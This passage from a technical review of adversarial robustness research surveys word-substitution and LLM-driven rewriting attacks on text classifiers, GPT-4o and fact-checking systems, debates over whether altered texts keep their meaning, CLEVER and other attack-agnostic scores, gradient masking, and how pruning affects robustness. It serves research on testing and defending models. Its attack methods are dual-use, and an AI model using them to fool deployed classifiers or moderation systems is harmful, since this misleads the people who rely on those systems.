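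Particle swarm optimization (PSO) replaces the ranking with a population of candidate texts. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one random substitution. In each round, every candidate may copy words from its own best version so far and from the best version in the whole population, and then may undergo another random substitution. The best version is the one with the highest score for the attacker's target label, which is a wrong label. The search ends when the model predicts that label or after 20 rounds. Candidates can recover from a bad early swap, which TextFooler never undoes, but PSO would also be unable to guide its search if the candidates' scores barely differed.

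Zang and colleagues also took their substitutes from HowNet, which describes words by about 2,000 basic units of meaning, and let words with the same units replace each other. On SST-2, another set of short film reviews, this gave about 11 substitutes per word, compared with three from WordNet. A greedy search with WordNet synonyms succeeded against BERT on 64.6% of the reviews. Using HowNet substitutes raised this to 74.8%, and replacing the greedy search with PSO raised it to 91.2%.

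### Misspellings and label-only attacks

DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack, ranks words by importance and misspells the top ones. Ren and colleagues quote a result in which "place in my heart" became "plcae in my herat". Readers can easily understand this, so the attack preserves meaning better than many synonym swaps do, but the model may no longer recognize the misspelled words. A spell checker in front of the model can correct most of them, so the attack's success rate depends on whether the tester includes one.

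Hard-label attacks on text, like those on images, start from a misclassified input and work back towards the original. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) introduced the first practical one in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. The attacker swaps random words for synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes, then puts back as many original words as possible while the label stays wrong, starting with those that increase similarity to the original the most. Finally, a genetic algorithm combines and alters 30 versions of the text for up to 100 rounds to find the wrongly labelled version closest in meaning to the original.

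This attack doesn't use confidence scores, so flat scores can't mislead the attacker. It also did better than TextFooler against BERT, reducing accuracy on MR to 7.4%, compared with TextFooler's 11.5%, while changing 10.7% of the words instead of 16.7%. On IMDB it reduced accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6%. An attacker with less information should not do better, so TextFooler's figures are loose upper bounds on robustness even for an ordinary BERT. Part of the gap may come from different rules, though, since Maheshwary and colleagues maximize sentence similarity but set no minimum for it. They also did not include the number of queries in their measures of success.

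### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

The main objection to these attacks is that many of the "errors" they cause are not errors, because a swap that changes the meaning may also change the correct label. Jin and colleagues list such failures themselves. Their attack changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money", and replacing "kid" with "girl" can make a sentence no longer follow from the one before it. They still considered the problem small. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.

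In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues got a worse result when they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, rather than whether the two sentences were "similar". They changed the question because people tend to call sentences similar when only a few words differ. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. Those from the earlier genetic-algorithm attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts, including kinds that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

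They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules until judges agreed, on average, that the changes preserved meaning. The new rules set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between swapped words (they list TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues give 0.7) and 0.98 between sentences. They also rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The attack's success rate against BERT fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, including Yelp (restaurant and business reviews) and MultiNLI (a more varied version of SNLI).

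| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's rules | Success with strict rules | Meaning rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The threshold for swapped words caused most of the drop in success. Without it, success on MR rose to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check changed the rate by only one point. A weak search does not explain the low success rates, because under the strict rules the older genetic search succeeded on only 12.0% of MR reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, despite using about 160 times as many queries. The genetic search was also a few points better under the loose rules. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic attack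 came from more lenient rules, not a better search.

Strict thresholds presumably throw out some valid examples too, so the true success rate of synonym swaps probably lies somewhere between the two columns. But an experiment by Zang and colleagues suggests that looser rules can add little except invalid examples. When they relaxed the rules of the genetic attack, its success against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. Over the same change, the share of successful examples that human raters still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two, the attack produced valid examples for about 49% of the reviews before and 47% after. (Raters are not perfect judges: they agreed with the official label on only 90% of the unaltered reviews.)

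Attacks that change a text's meaning can distort the comparison between an original model and a compressed one. If an attack replaces "1/10" with "7", a model that changes its answer has handled the text correctly, but the test counts the change as an error. A compressed model whose answer did not depend on the number would score as more robust.

### Attacks written by language models

Researchers also use language models to write the altered text. PromptAttack, a method from 2023, had a model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase without guidance. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used one model to explain the target's answer, a second to turn the explanation into instructions, a third to rewrite the text and a fourth to check that the meaning was the same. The process repeated for up to eight rounds and used only the target's label. It often succeeded against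 GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large language models from 2024, while PromptAttack almost never did.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop with a limit of ten queries. Its attack succeeded on roughly 20% to 40% of claims sent to modern fact-checking systems, while TextFooler and similar attacks succeeded on at most 3.9%. The comparison is uneven because the older attacks need confidence scores, which these systems do not reveal, so they had to be run on surrogates.

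These attacks need few queries and no confidence scores, so they can still work when the target model's confidence barely changes between inputs. It is still uncertain whether the rewritten text keeps the original meaning, because another language model judges this. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message.

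Recent benchmarks still mostly use old attacks. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested defences with TextFooler and TextBugger, a 2018 attack that mixes misspellings with synonym swaps. They explain that neither TextAttack, the standard software library for such tests, nor its main alternative contains attacks from after 2020. They ran both attacks with TextAttack's default settings, and both attacks use confidence scores to choose which parts of a text to change.

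## What do attack-agnostic scores measure, and when do they contradict attacks?

An attack gives only an upper limit on what a model withstands, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. Attack-agnostic scores estimate a lower limit without running an attack, by estimating how far an input can move before the label could change. This is attractive for comparing a compressed model with the original, because the tester doesn't have to find an attack that works equally well on both. But most of these scores use gradients, and some compression steps remove them.

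### A gap divided by a slope

Let *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) be the logit of class *j*, and let *c* be the class the model predicts for the input *x*<sub>0</sub>. The gap to a rival class *j* is

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$$

The label stays the same as long as every gap is positive. Suppose that near *x*<sub>0</sub> the gap to class *j* changes by at most *L*<sub>j</sub> per unit of distance. This *L*<sub>j</sub> is the gap's local Lipschitz constant. For any small change δ,

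$$g_j(x_0+\delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x_0) - L_j\lVert\delta\rVert$$

and the right-hand side is positive while ‖δ‖ is less than *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>0</sub>)/*L*<sub>j</sub>. No change smaller than

$$\beta = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

can therefore alter the label. If the gap is 2 and the constant is 4, the safe distance is 0.5. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved this bound and built a score called CLEVER on it. If the constant holds only within a radius *R* of the input, the safe distance can't exceed *R*.

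The class with the second-highest logit usually sets the minimum safe distance, but a lower-ranked class can set it if its gap to the top logit can shrink fast enough. For example, a gap of 3 that can shrink by 10 per unit of distance gives a safe distance of only 0.3.

The constant is the maximum length of the gap's gradient in the region. For L2 changes, the tester uses the gradient's L2 length. For L-infinity changes, the tester adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker can push every pixel in its worst direction at once.

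The bound is calculated as if the steepest slope in the region continued in a straight line until the label changed, so the real distance may be much greater. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, describes the bound as having little practical use on its own, because ordinary training does nothing to make the gaps large compared with the slopes.

### How CLEVER estimates the slope

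Nobody can check the gradient at every point near an image, so CLEVER uses a sample:

1. The tester picks a random point within distance *R* of the image and computes the length of the gap's gradient there.
2. The tester does this for 1,024 points and keeps only the largest length.
3. After 500 such batches, the tester has 500 maxima and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them.
4. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the constant. The score is the gap divided by this estimate, or *R* if that is smaller.

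With these settings, which are those of Weng and colleagues, one image and one rival class require 512,000 gradients.

The fit is needed because the largest value in a sample usually falls short of the true maximum. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of rescaled batch maxima converges as the batches grow, its limit belongs to one of three families. Of these, the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit, so it suits gradients that are bounded. In an invented example, the batch maxima lie between 3.2 and 3.8, with fewer near the top, and the fit estimates the upper limit at 4.0. Dividing a gap of 2 by 4.0 gives a score of 0.5. Dividing by the largest observed value, 3.8, would have given 0.53, which is slightly too optimistic.

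For nearly all images, a statistical test found no significant misfit, but the estimated endpoint could still be wrong. An ImageNet picture has so many colour values that half a million random points can easily miss a small steep region without affecting the fit.

### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested 11 fully connected or convolutional networks. They ran two white-box attacks, and both fooled every network on every image. Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) was the stronger one for L2 changes. It searches for the smallest change that fools the network. A correct lower bound on the size of that change should never exceed the size of a successful attack.

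The table gives the L2 results for 100 ImageNet pictures, with a random wrong class as the attacker's target.

| Network | Average change found by CW | Average CLEVER score | Images where the score exceeded the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

When the target was the least likely class, the shares in the last column were 25%, 4% and 4%. The score was wrong as a lower bound on those images, though Weng and colleagues note that the error was usually small. For L-infinity changes, the score never exceeded the change the attack needed on these three networks, but it was also very low. On ResNet-50, the average score was 0.002, while the better attack needed an average change of 0.012.

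The averages in the table also rank the three networks in opposite orders. The attack distortions differ by less than 10%, so their order may be due to chance. Neither column is a sound basis for ranking networks this close together.

The CLEVER score contradicted the attack more seriously on one of the smaller networks, a handwritten-digit classifier with a *bounded ReLU*, a function that cuts off each activation at a ceiling. Its average score for the least likely class was 3.312, compared with 1.257 for the same network without the ceiling. CW needed a change of 2.349 with the ceiling and 2.377 without it. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as a sign that the ceiling had made the network more resilient, but CW did not need a larger change to fool it. The score probably rose because an activation above its ceiling no longer responds to the input, which makes the sampled gradients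 shorter. Quantization also cuts off activations that fall outside its range.

### Why testers don't simply prove a bound

A proven limit on the slope would remove the sampling problem. The simplest way to get one is to multiply together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input. The worst case for one layer rarely coincides with the worst case for the next, so the product is usually far above the true maximum slope.

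Attention makes the calculation harder still. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A small case shows why. Let each token be a single number, with all weights equal to 1, and let a token *q* attend to two others, *R* and −*R*. The attention weights are the softmax of *qR* and −*qR*, and the output is

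$$R\,\tanh(qR)$$

The slope of this function at *q* = 0 is *R*². It is 100 when *R* is 10 and 10,000 when *R* is 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for every input.

In practice, normalization layers limit the size of the token vectors, which keeps attention's Lipschitz constant finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (*How Smooth Is Attention?*, 2024) showed that this constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens for one attention layer. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root. If a model drops half its tokens, the square-root limit for the later attention layers falls by about 29%. But the limit doesn't cover the dropping step, so the lower figure is not evidence that the model is more robust.

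Lipschitz bounds multiply as layers are stacked. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 145 million parameters with bounded global Lipschitz constants. With a constant below 10, the model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10<sup>264</sup>. Dividing a gap of 2 by that number gives a guarantee too small to be useful. The model stayed far from this worst case in practice, and its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

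*LipNeXt* (2026), which extends provable robustness to image models with a billion parameters, avoids the problem by leaving out attention, whose slope is hard to control. *WARP* (2026) avoids it by certifying only the part of a text Transformer that follows a repaired inner layer. Its safe distance therefore applies to changes in an internal vector, which don't correspond to any particular change of words. For an ordinary Transformer, testers must rely on estimates from sampled gradients.

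### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a simple way to make such an estimate fail. Take a fragile network *g* and round its input before the network receives it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\text{ceil}(cx)}{c}, \qquad f(x) = g(h(x))$$

With *c* = 255, the rounding is about as fine as the colour levels in an ordinary image file, so the network *f* makes nearly the same mistakes as *g*. But *h* is a step function, so the gradient of *f* is zero except at the jumps, where a random point almost never lands.

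Suppose the input is a single number and the gap starts at 2 and shrinks by 4 per unit of distance, so the label changes at a distance of 0.5. Rounding moves that point by at most 1/255, or about 0.004, but it makes all 512,000 sampled gradients zero. The estimated constant is then zero, the gap divided by it is infinite, and the score rises to its cap *R*. Weng and colleagues had set *R* at 5, which is ten times the true distance.

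CLEVER's bound applies only to Lipschitz functions, and a staircase isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. The ramps can be so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss them. For a picture with 150,528 colour values, they would have to be extremely narrow, because each value has its own chance of landing on one. Quantized models don't need this change, since ordinary rounding has no ramps.

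Goodfellow adds that computers store numbers with limited precision, so any function they compute can change only in small jumps. Activations can also become so extreme that their gradients round to zero. The tester then gets a high score with no warning of the error.

### The reply from CLEVER's authors

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a white-box tool, so the tester knows about the rounding and can work around it. They used the substitute gradients of Athalye and colleagues, which treat the rounding as if it did nothing. In the example above, every sampled slope would again be 4 and the score would return to 0.5.

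They also pointed out that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids problems from a saturated softmax at the end of the network. This only partly answers Goodfellow, who was describing saturated units anywhere in the network.

Their test used a 121-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network, and 100 ImageNet pictures. They either reduced each colour from eight bits to three or compressed the picture as a JPEG file before classifying it. The scores with substitute gradients were:

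| Processing before the network | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Three bits per colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising to the cap, so the substitution removed the false top score. The test does not show that the new scores are accurate. Weng and colleagues report only one set of attack distortions for these pictures (0.206, 0.528 and 0.661) and no separate attack results for the networks with added processing.

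They also proposed a second-order score for smooth networks. It uses the slope *b* at the image itself and the greatest curvature *a* nearby, which limits how fast the slope can change. With a gap of γ, the safe distance is

$$\epsilon = \frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}}{a}$$

With a gap of 2, a slope of 3 and a curvature of 2, the second-order score is 0.56. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average score for the least likely class was 0.057 with the original method and 0.051 with the second-order version, while the CW attack needed a change of 0.310. The second-order version doesn't help with rounding, because a flat step has no slope or curvature.

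The two sides disagree less than it seems. Goodfellow accepts that testers may get reasonable estimates if they know why the gradients disappeared and can remove the cause. Testers of a quantized model know the cause, since the rounding is part of the design. But to remove it they must replace every rounding step, and treating dozens of successive steps as if they did nothing is a much cruder approximation than treating a single step at the input that way.

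### Which compression steps create stairs?

Rounding only the weights changes the slopes of a model's output but doesn't turn it into steps, because the weights stay fixed while the input changes. If a layer multiplies its input by 0.537 and quantization changes this to 0.54, the output still rises smoothly, with a slope of 0.54. CLEVER therefore still works on a model with three- or four-bit weights and unrounded activations, if the software can compute the model's gradients.

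Rounding the inputs or activations introduces flat steps into the model's output as a function of its input. If all the information passes through at least one rounding operation, every gradient is zero and the score reaches its cap.

Rounding can also remove only part of a Transformer's gradient. Transformers have *skip connections*, which carry each token's vector past the attention and feed-forward parts and add it back afterwards. Some quantization schemes round only the inputs to matrix multiplications. If the skip connections, the first layer and the classifier remain unrounded, some gradient still passes through them. This partial loss is harder to notice than a gradient of zero, because the score looks ordinary even though it leaves out much of the model's sensitivity.

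Pruning, low-rank factorization, weight sharing and distillation change the weights or the number of layers, but they don't turn the output into a step function. With token dropping, the output varies smoothly as long as the same tokens are kept, but it can jump when a different token survives. Random samples capture the smooth variation and miss the jumps.

*HYDRA* (2020), a method for pruning robust convolutional networks, switched its tests from projected gradient descent to transfer attacks and Square Attack after adding quantization, because the quantized networks had discontinuous gradients. CLEVER has no equally good substitute for computing gradients. One alternative is to measure slopes between random pairs of points, as in an older method that Weng and colleagues tried. On one digit classifier, it gave an average safe distance of 8.0, while CW fooled the network with a change of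 2.6. The estimate was too high because random pairs rarely lie along the steepest direction, so the slopes between them are too small.

### Measuring gradient masking

Since masking can mislead both attacks and scores, it would help to measure it directly. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tried several measures on 25 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and two worked best. The first is the cosine similarity between the change made by FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, and the change made by ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). If the gradient is informative, both changes should point in roughly the same direction, so the similarity should be high. The second measures how much PGD changes direction from one step to the next.

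A third measure, the linearization error, compares the model's actual output with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. It also tended to be high in networks with masking.

The table gives accuracy under four attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. SPSA is a score-based black-box attack.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
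| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, failed run | 73.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| HYDRA | 64.5% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 54.5% | 0.70 |

The failed run looks very robust under FGSM but has no robustness under AutoAttack. The problem with Adversarial Interpolation was harder to detect, because PGD and the black-box attack both missed it. However, its similarity of 0.45 was well below the range of 0.65 to 0.77 for published defences without signs of masking. HYDRA's pruned network was within that range, so pruning did not produce obvious masking there, although the network had a higher linearization error than those defences had.

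The ordinary ResNet-18 also has a low similarity, even though PGD breaks it easily, so a low value alone doesn't prove that a model's adversarial examples are hard for attackers to find. Gomes adds that typical values depend on the architecture, so testers need a robust reference model of the same kind. These experiments provide none for Transformers. All the measures also need gradients, and a fully rounded model has none unless the tester supplies substitutes.

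*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) applied a simpler version of the same check to language models. It accepted an adversarially trained model only if a ten-step attack and a single-step attack gave nearly the same error. It used the difference to check for masking, not to score robustness, because a small difference can also mean that both attacks are equally weak.

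### Newer scores, and how few tests cover compressed models

*GREAT Score* (2023) needs no gradients. The tester runs the model on artificially generated images and averages

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\cdot\;\max\Big(p_y(x) - \max_{k\ne y}p_k(x),\; 0\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the confidence in the correct class. This is supposed to be a lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label. But the formula contains no slope. A model that gives the correct class 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01 scores 1.23 whether it is fragile or not, while CW fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network in the 2018 CLEVER tests with an average change of 0.195. The figure can't be a guarantee for an ordinary network.

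GREAT Score also rises when all the logits are multiplied by a constant above 1, even though this changes no predicted label. The scaling doesn't affect CLEVER, which divides the logit gap by the slope, because both grow by the same factor. Testers using GREAT Score therefore have to choose a scale, and the original method used the one that best matched attack results.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) avoids the attack by choosing the scale that best matches accuracy on unaltered images. Its ranking of 17 CIFAR-10 models had a correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench's, and its ranking of five ImageNet models matched RobustBench's exactly. All 22 models were built to be robust. Compression can change robustness and accuracy on unaltered images in different directions, so a score tuned to that accuracy may be unreliable for comparing an original model with its compressed version.

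In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) proposed a score based on where in an image a model is sensitive, rather than on an estimated distance. They hypothesized that a robust model is most sensitive along the edges and shapes in an image, while a fragile one is sensitive in scattered places. The tester computes one gradient per image, converts the image and the gradient into edge maps, and measures how well the maps overlap. Ten unlabelled public images are enough to compute the score.

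In tests on 38 models, including vision Transformers and vision-language models, the new score ranked an average of 84% of model pairs in the same order as an attack did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. CLEVER reached 81% on image classifiers but only 43% on large vision-language models, which answer in free text and have no fixed set of rival classes. The new score reached 73% on those models, but there were only five of them, so this figure rests on ten pairs. The new score was also less reliable for plain vision Transformers than for convolutional networks, because the Transformers' gradients looked fragmented along the patches.

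Rounding would probably change this score in the opposite direction from CLEVER. If every gradient is zero, the gradient's edge map is empty and overlaps with nothing, so a quantized model would look fragile instead of perfectly robust, as it would under CLEVER.

*PRBench* (2025) measures the chance that a random change to an input, within a set radius, leaves the model's predicted label unchanged. DeiT-Ti, a small vision Transformer, scored 98.23% after ordinary training and 99.68% after adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% and 42.71%, respectively. The score is accurate for typical noise, but it barely distinguishes two models that perform very differently under attack.

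Very little of this work concerns compressed Transformers. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, from June 2026, derives formulas for several architectures, including Transformers, but it proposes a general score, not a test of compression. No study seems to have used CLEVER or any of these newer scores to compare a Transformer with its compressed version.

Research on other compressed networks mostly concerns proofs of robustness. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) covers methods for training pruned and quantized networks to be provably robust. It describes an earlier method for quantized networks that uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each number in the network can take. Interval bounds still work when the network rounds its numbers, because the tester can round both ends of each interval.

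*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) argues that pruning never worsens a guarantee obtained by multiplying layer constants. The argument covers feed-forward networks that control agents, and it concerns the guarantee, not the model's actual sensitivity. The paper itself says that a tighter local bound can move either way. Setting a weight to zero can even make a matrix stretch some inputs more:

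$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} \;\text{stretches by at most } 1.41, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \;\text{by up to } 1.62$$

Pruning may also shrink the gap between classes, which reduces the safe distance even if the slope stays the same.

### When a score and an attack disagree

The tester should first check that the score and the attack use the same distance. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 × 224 RGB image has an L2 size of about 12, so a successful attack of that size doesn't contradict an L2 score of 0.5.

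If an attack succeeds within the supposed safe distance, the tester can use the adversarial example to help find the error. Suppose the gap is 2, the estimated constant is 4 and the attacker changes the label at a distance of 0.2. The gap must have fallen by at least 2 over that distance, so its average slope was at least 10. The tester can compute gradients along the line between the two inputs. If some of them are that steep, the random samples missed a steep region. If they are all near zero while the gap falls, the gap has jumps that the gradients don't show.

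| Disagreement | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| High score, successful attack | Masked gradients | Check for a falling gap with near-zero gradients along the line to the adversarial example, then recompute the score with substitute gradients |
| High score, successful attack | Samples missed a steep region | Look for gradients above the estimated constant on the same line |
| High score, successful attack | The score uses another norm or describes random noise | Measure the attack's change in the score's own norm, on the same input |
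| Low score, failed attack | Loose bound | Compute a tighter bound and see whether the safe distance grows |
| Low score, failed attack | Weak attack, or masked gradients that mislead it | Add queries and restarts, use substitute gradients, and try another type of attack |
| Opposite rankings of two models | The attack suits one model better | Rank the models again by the smallest harmful change that any of several attacks finds |
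| Opposite rankings of two models | The bound is looser, or masking is stronger, for one model | Compare the score with the smallest known harmful change on each input, separately for each model |
| Opposite rankings of two models | Different norms or confidence scales | Use one norm for both, and check that multiplying the logits by a constant leaves the score unchanged |

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) combines the best results of many attacks on the same model and measures how far each attack falls short of them. This can expose a weak attack, but not a weakness that every attack in the collection shares.

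Two attacks can rank the same models differently, so a score that contradicts one attack isn't necessarily wrong. *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* compared two image Transformers with a perturbation limit of 1/255. Under PGD, DINOv2-Giant kept 12.12% accuracy and MoCo kept 5.98%. Under AutoAttack, DINOv2-Giant kept 3.28% and MoCo kept 3.88%. A score that ranked MoCo higher would have contradicted PGD but agreed with AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

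Wang and colleagues compared seven vision-language models and found that one vision Transformer ranked first under PGD but usually fifth by their score. They did not establish which ranking was right, and the question is still open. A stronger attack that broke this model far more often would count against PGD's ranking. If the model stayed in first place under several different strong attacks, the score would more likely be wrong.

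A score's claimed safe distance for an input is wrong if an attack finds an example within that distance that a person would still label correctly but that fools the model as it will actually run. If the distance was proven rather than estimated, there must be an error in the proof, the code or the numerical precision. One such example doesn't refute an average score, which may still describe most inputs correctly.

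A high score can be wrong even when an attack fails, because both may have missed a region where the model's output changes steeply, and for the same reason. This is especially likely if both relied on the same masked gradients. A low score doesn't prove that a model is fragile, since the bound may be loose.

If the score is a true lower bound, the real distance lies between it and the distance found by the best attack. In the 2018 tests, the average score and average attack distance were 0.30 and 0.65 for ResNet-50, and 0.44 and 0.60 for MobileNet. MobileNet's range lies inside ResNet-50's, so even if the scores were perfectly reliable, one could not tell from these figures which network was more robust.

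## Does pruning make an image Transformer more robust?

No test so far shows that pruning alone makes an image Transformer harder to fool. Training that prepares a Transformer for pruning can make it much easier to fool, even before pruning begins. Few researchers have tested pruned Transformers, and most evidence on pruning and robustness comes from convolutional networks.

### The dispute over convolutional networks

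Early experiments gave conflicting results, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. In an unpublished analysis from 2018, pruned networks did worse than the originals under FGSM, and neither withstood PGD. In the same year, Guo and colleagues found that sparse networks were more robust than dense ones until sparsity passed a threshold, and their CLEVER scores were consistent with this. Jordao and Pedrini later reported gains from removing whole filters and layers. The two groups that found gains retrained their networks after pruning and did not test them with PGD. Both choices may account for some of the improvement.

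Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) ran a much larger comparison in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, with 3,048 measurements across four convolutional networks, nine pruning methods, several compression levels and three white-box attacks. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They pruned individual weights in rounds, each time removing the half of the remaining weights with the smallest absolute values and then retraining the network. The last three columns give robust accuracy at the highest strength they tried for each attack.

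| Weights kept | Unaltered images | PGD (L-infinity, 1/255) | Carlini and Wagner (L2) | Few-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.57% | 34.77% | 21.64% | 27.66% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 37.73% | 24.30% | 31.02% |
| 25% | 86.58% | 34.69% | 18.75% | 26.44% |
| 12.5% | 86.82% | 25.78% | 14.69% | 18.28% |
| 6.25% | 86.01% | 15.78% | 9.22% | 10.23% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. With 6.25% of its weights left, the network was slightly more accurate on these images than the original but had lost more than half its robust accuracy. The gains in robust accuracy with 50% of the weights left are about three points, and the attacks used only 256 images, so chance or the additional training could explain them. The losses with 12.5% or less of the weights left are too large for either to explain.

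In an exception to the pattern, networks with whole filters removed often kept more robust accuracy than the original under the L2 attack, even at high compression. Merkle and colleagues called this intriguing but did not explain it. They had assumed that pruning doesn't cause gradient masking, so they used only gradient-based attacks. Since the improvement appeared under only one attack, that attack may have worked badly on the pruned networks, and a black-box attack would have been a useful check.

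Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, reached a more negative conclusion. They pruned two ResNets by half, by removing channels, shrinking kernels or removing single weights, and every pruned version did worse than its original under PGD. But PGD also pushed the originals below 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10. All the networks failed, but they differed in how fast they failed and how large their errors became.

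### Why a compressible layer is easier to attack

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation of how pruning and robustness interact. It examines *compressibility*, which means that a layer's output depends mostly on a small part of the layer, so an engineer could remove the rest with little effect.

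A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron. A layer has neuron compressibility if a few rows contain most of the total weight. It has spectral compressibility if a few of its singular values are much larger than the others. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. When most of them are small, low-rank factorization can approximate the matrix closely.

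To measure either property, list the row sizes or the singular values as a vector θ. Keep the *k* largest entries, set the others to zero and call the result θ<sub>k</sub>. The layer is compressible with error ε if

$$\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert_q}{\lVert\theta\rVert_q} \le \epsilon$$

With *q* = 1, ε is the share of the total that the discarded entries held. (This ε is unrelated to the limit on an attacker's changes.) The spread β describes how uneven the kept entries are. The smallest kept entry equals (1 − β) times the largest.

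Doubling every weight doubles how far the layer stretches its input but leaves ε and β unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues therefore separated the shape of a layer from its overall size. For singular values with an error of exactly ε at *q* = 1, they proved that

$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\lVert W\rVert_F$$

The left-hand side is the largest singular value, the most the layer can amplify a change in its input. On the right, *h* is the number of rows, and ‖*W*‖<sub>F</sub> measures the overall size of *W* as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

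Suppose one layer has singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another has 9.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Both have an overall size of 10 after rounding, but the worst-case amplification is 5 in the first layer and 9.9 in the second.

Now apply the theorem with *k* = 1, which makes β zero. Keeping only the largest value discards 15 of 20 in the even layer, so ε is 0.75 and the bound is 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 5, which is exact. In the concentrated layer it discards 2.4 of 12.3, so ε is about 0.2 and the bound is about 16.1. That is well above the true 9.9, and a high upper bound doesn't prove that the amplification is high. The appendix therefore adds a lower bound:

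$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\lVert W\rVert_F$$

For the concentrated layer this gives about 9.2. A layer of this size and compressibility must therefore have at least one very sensitive direction.

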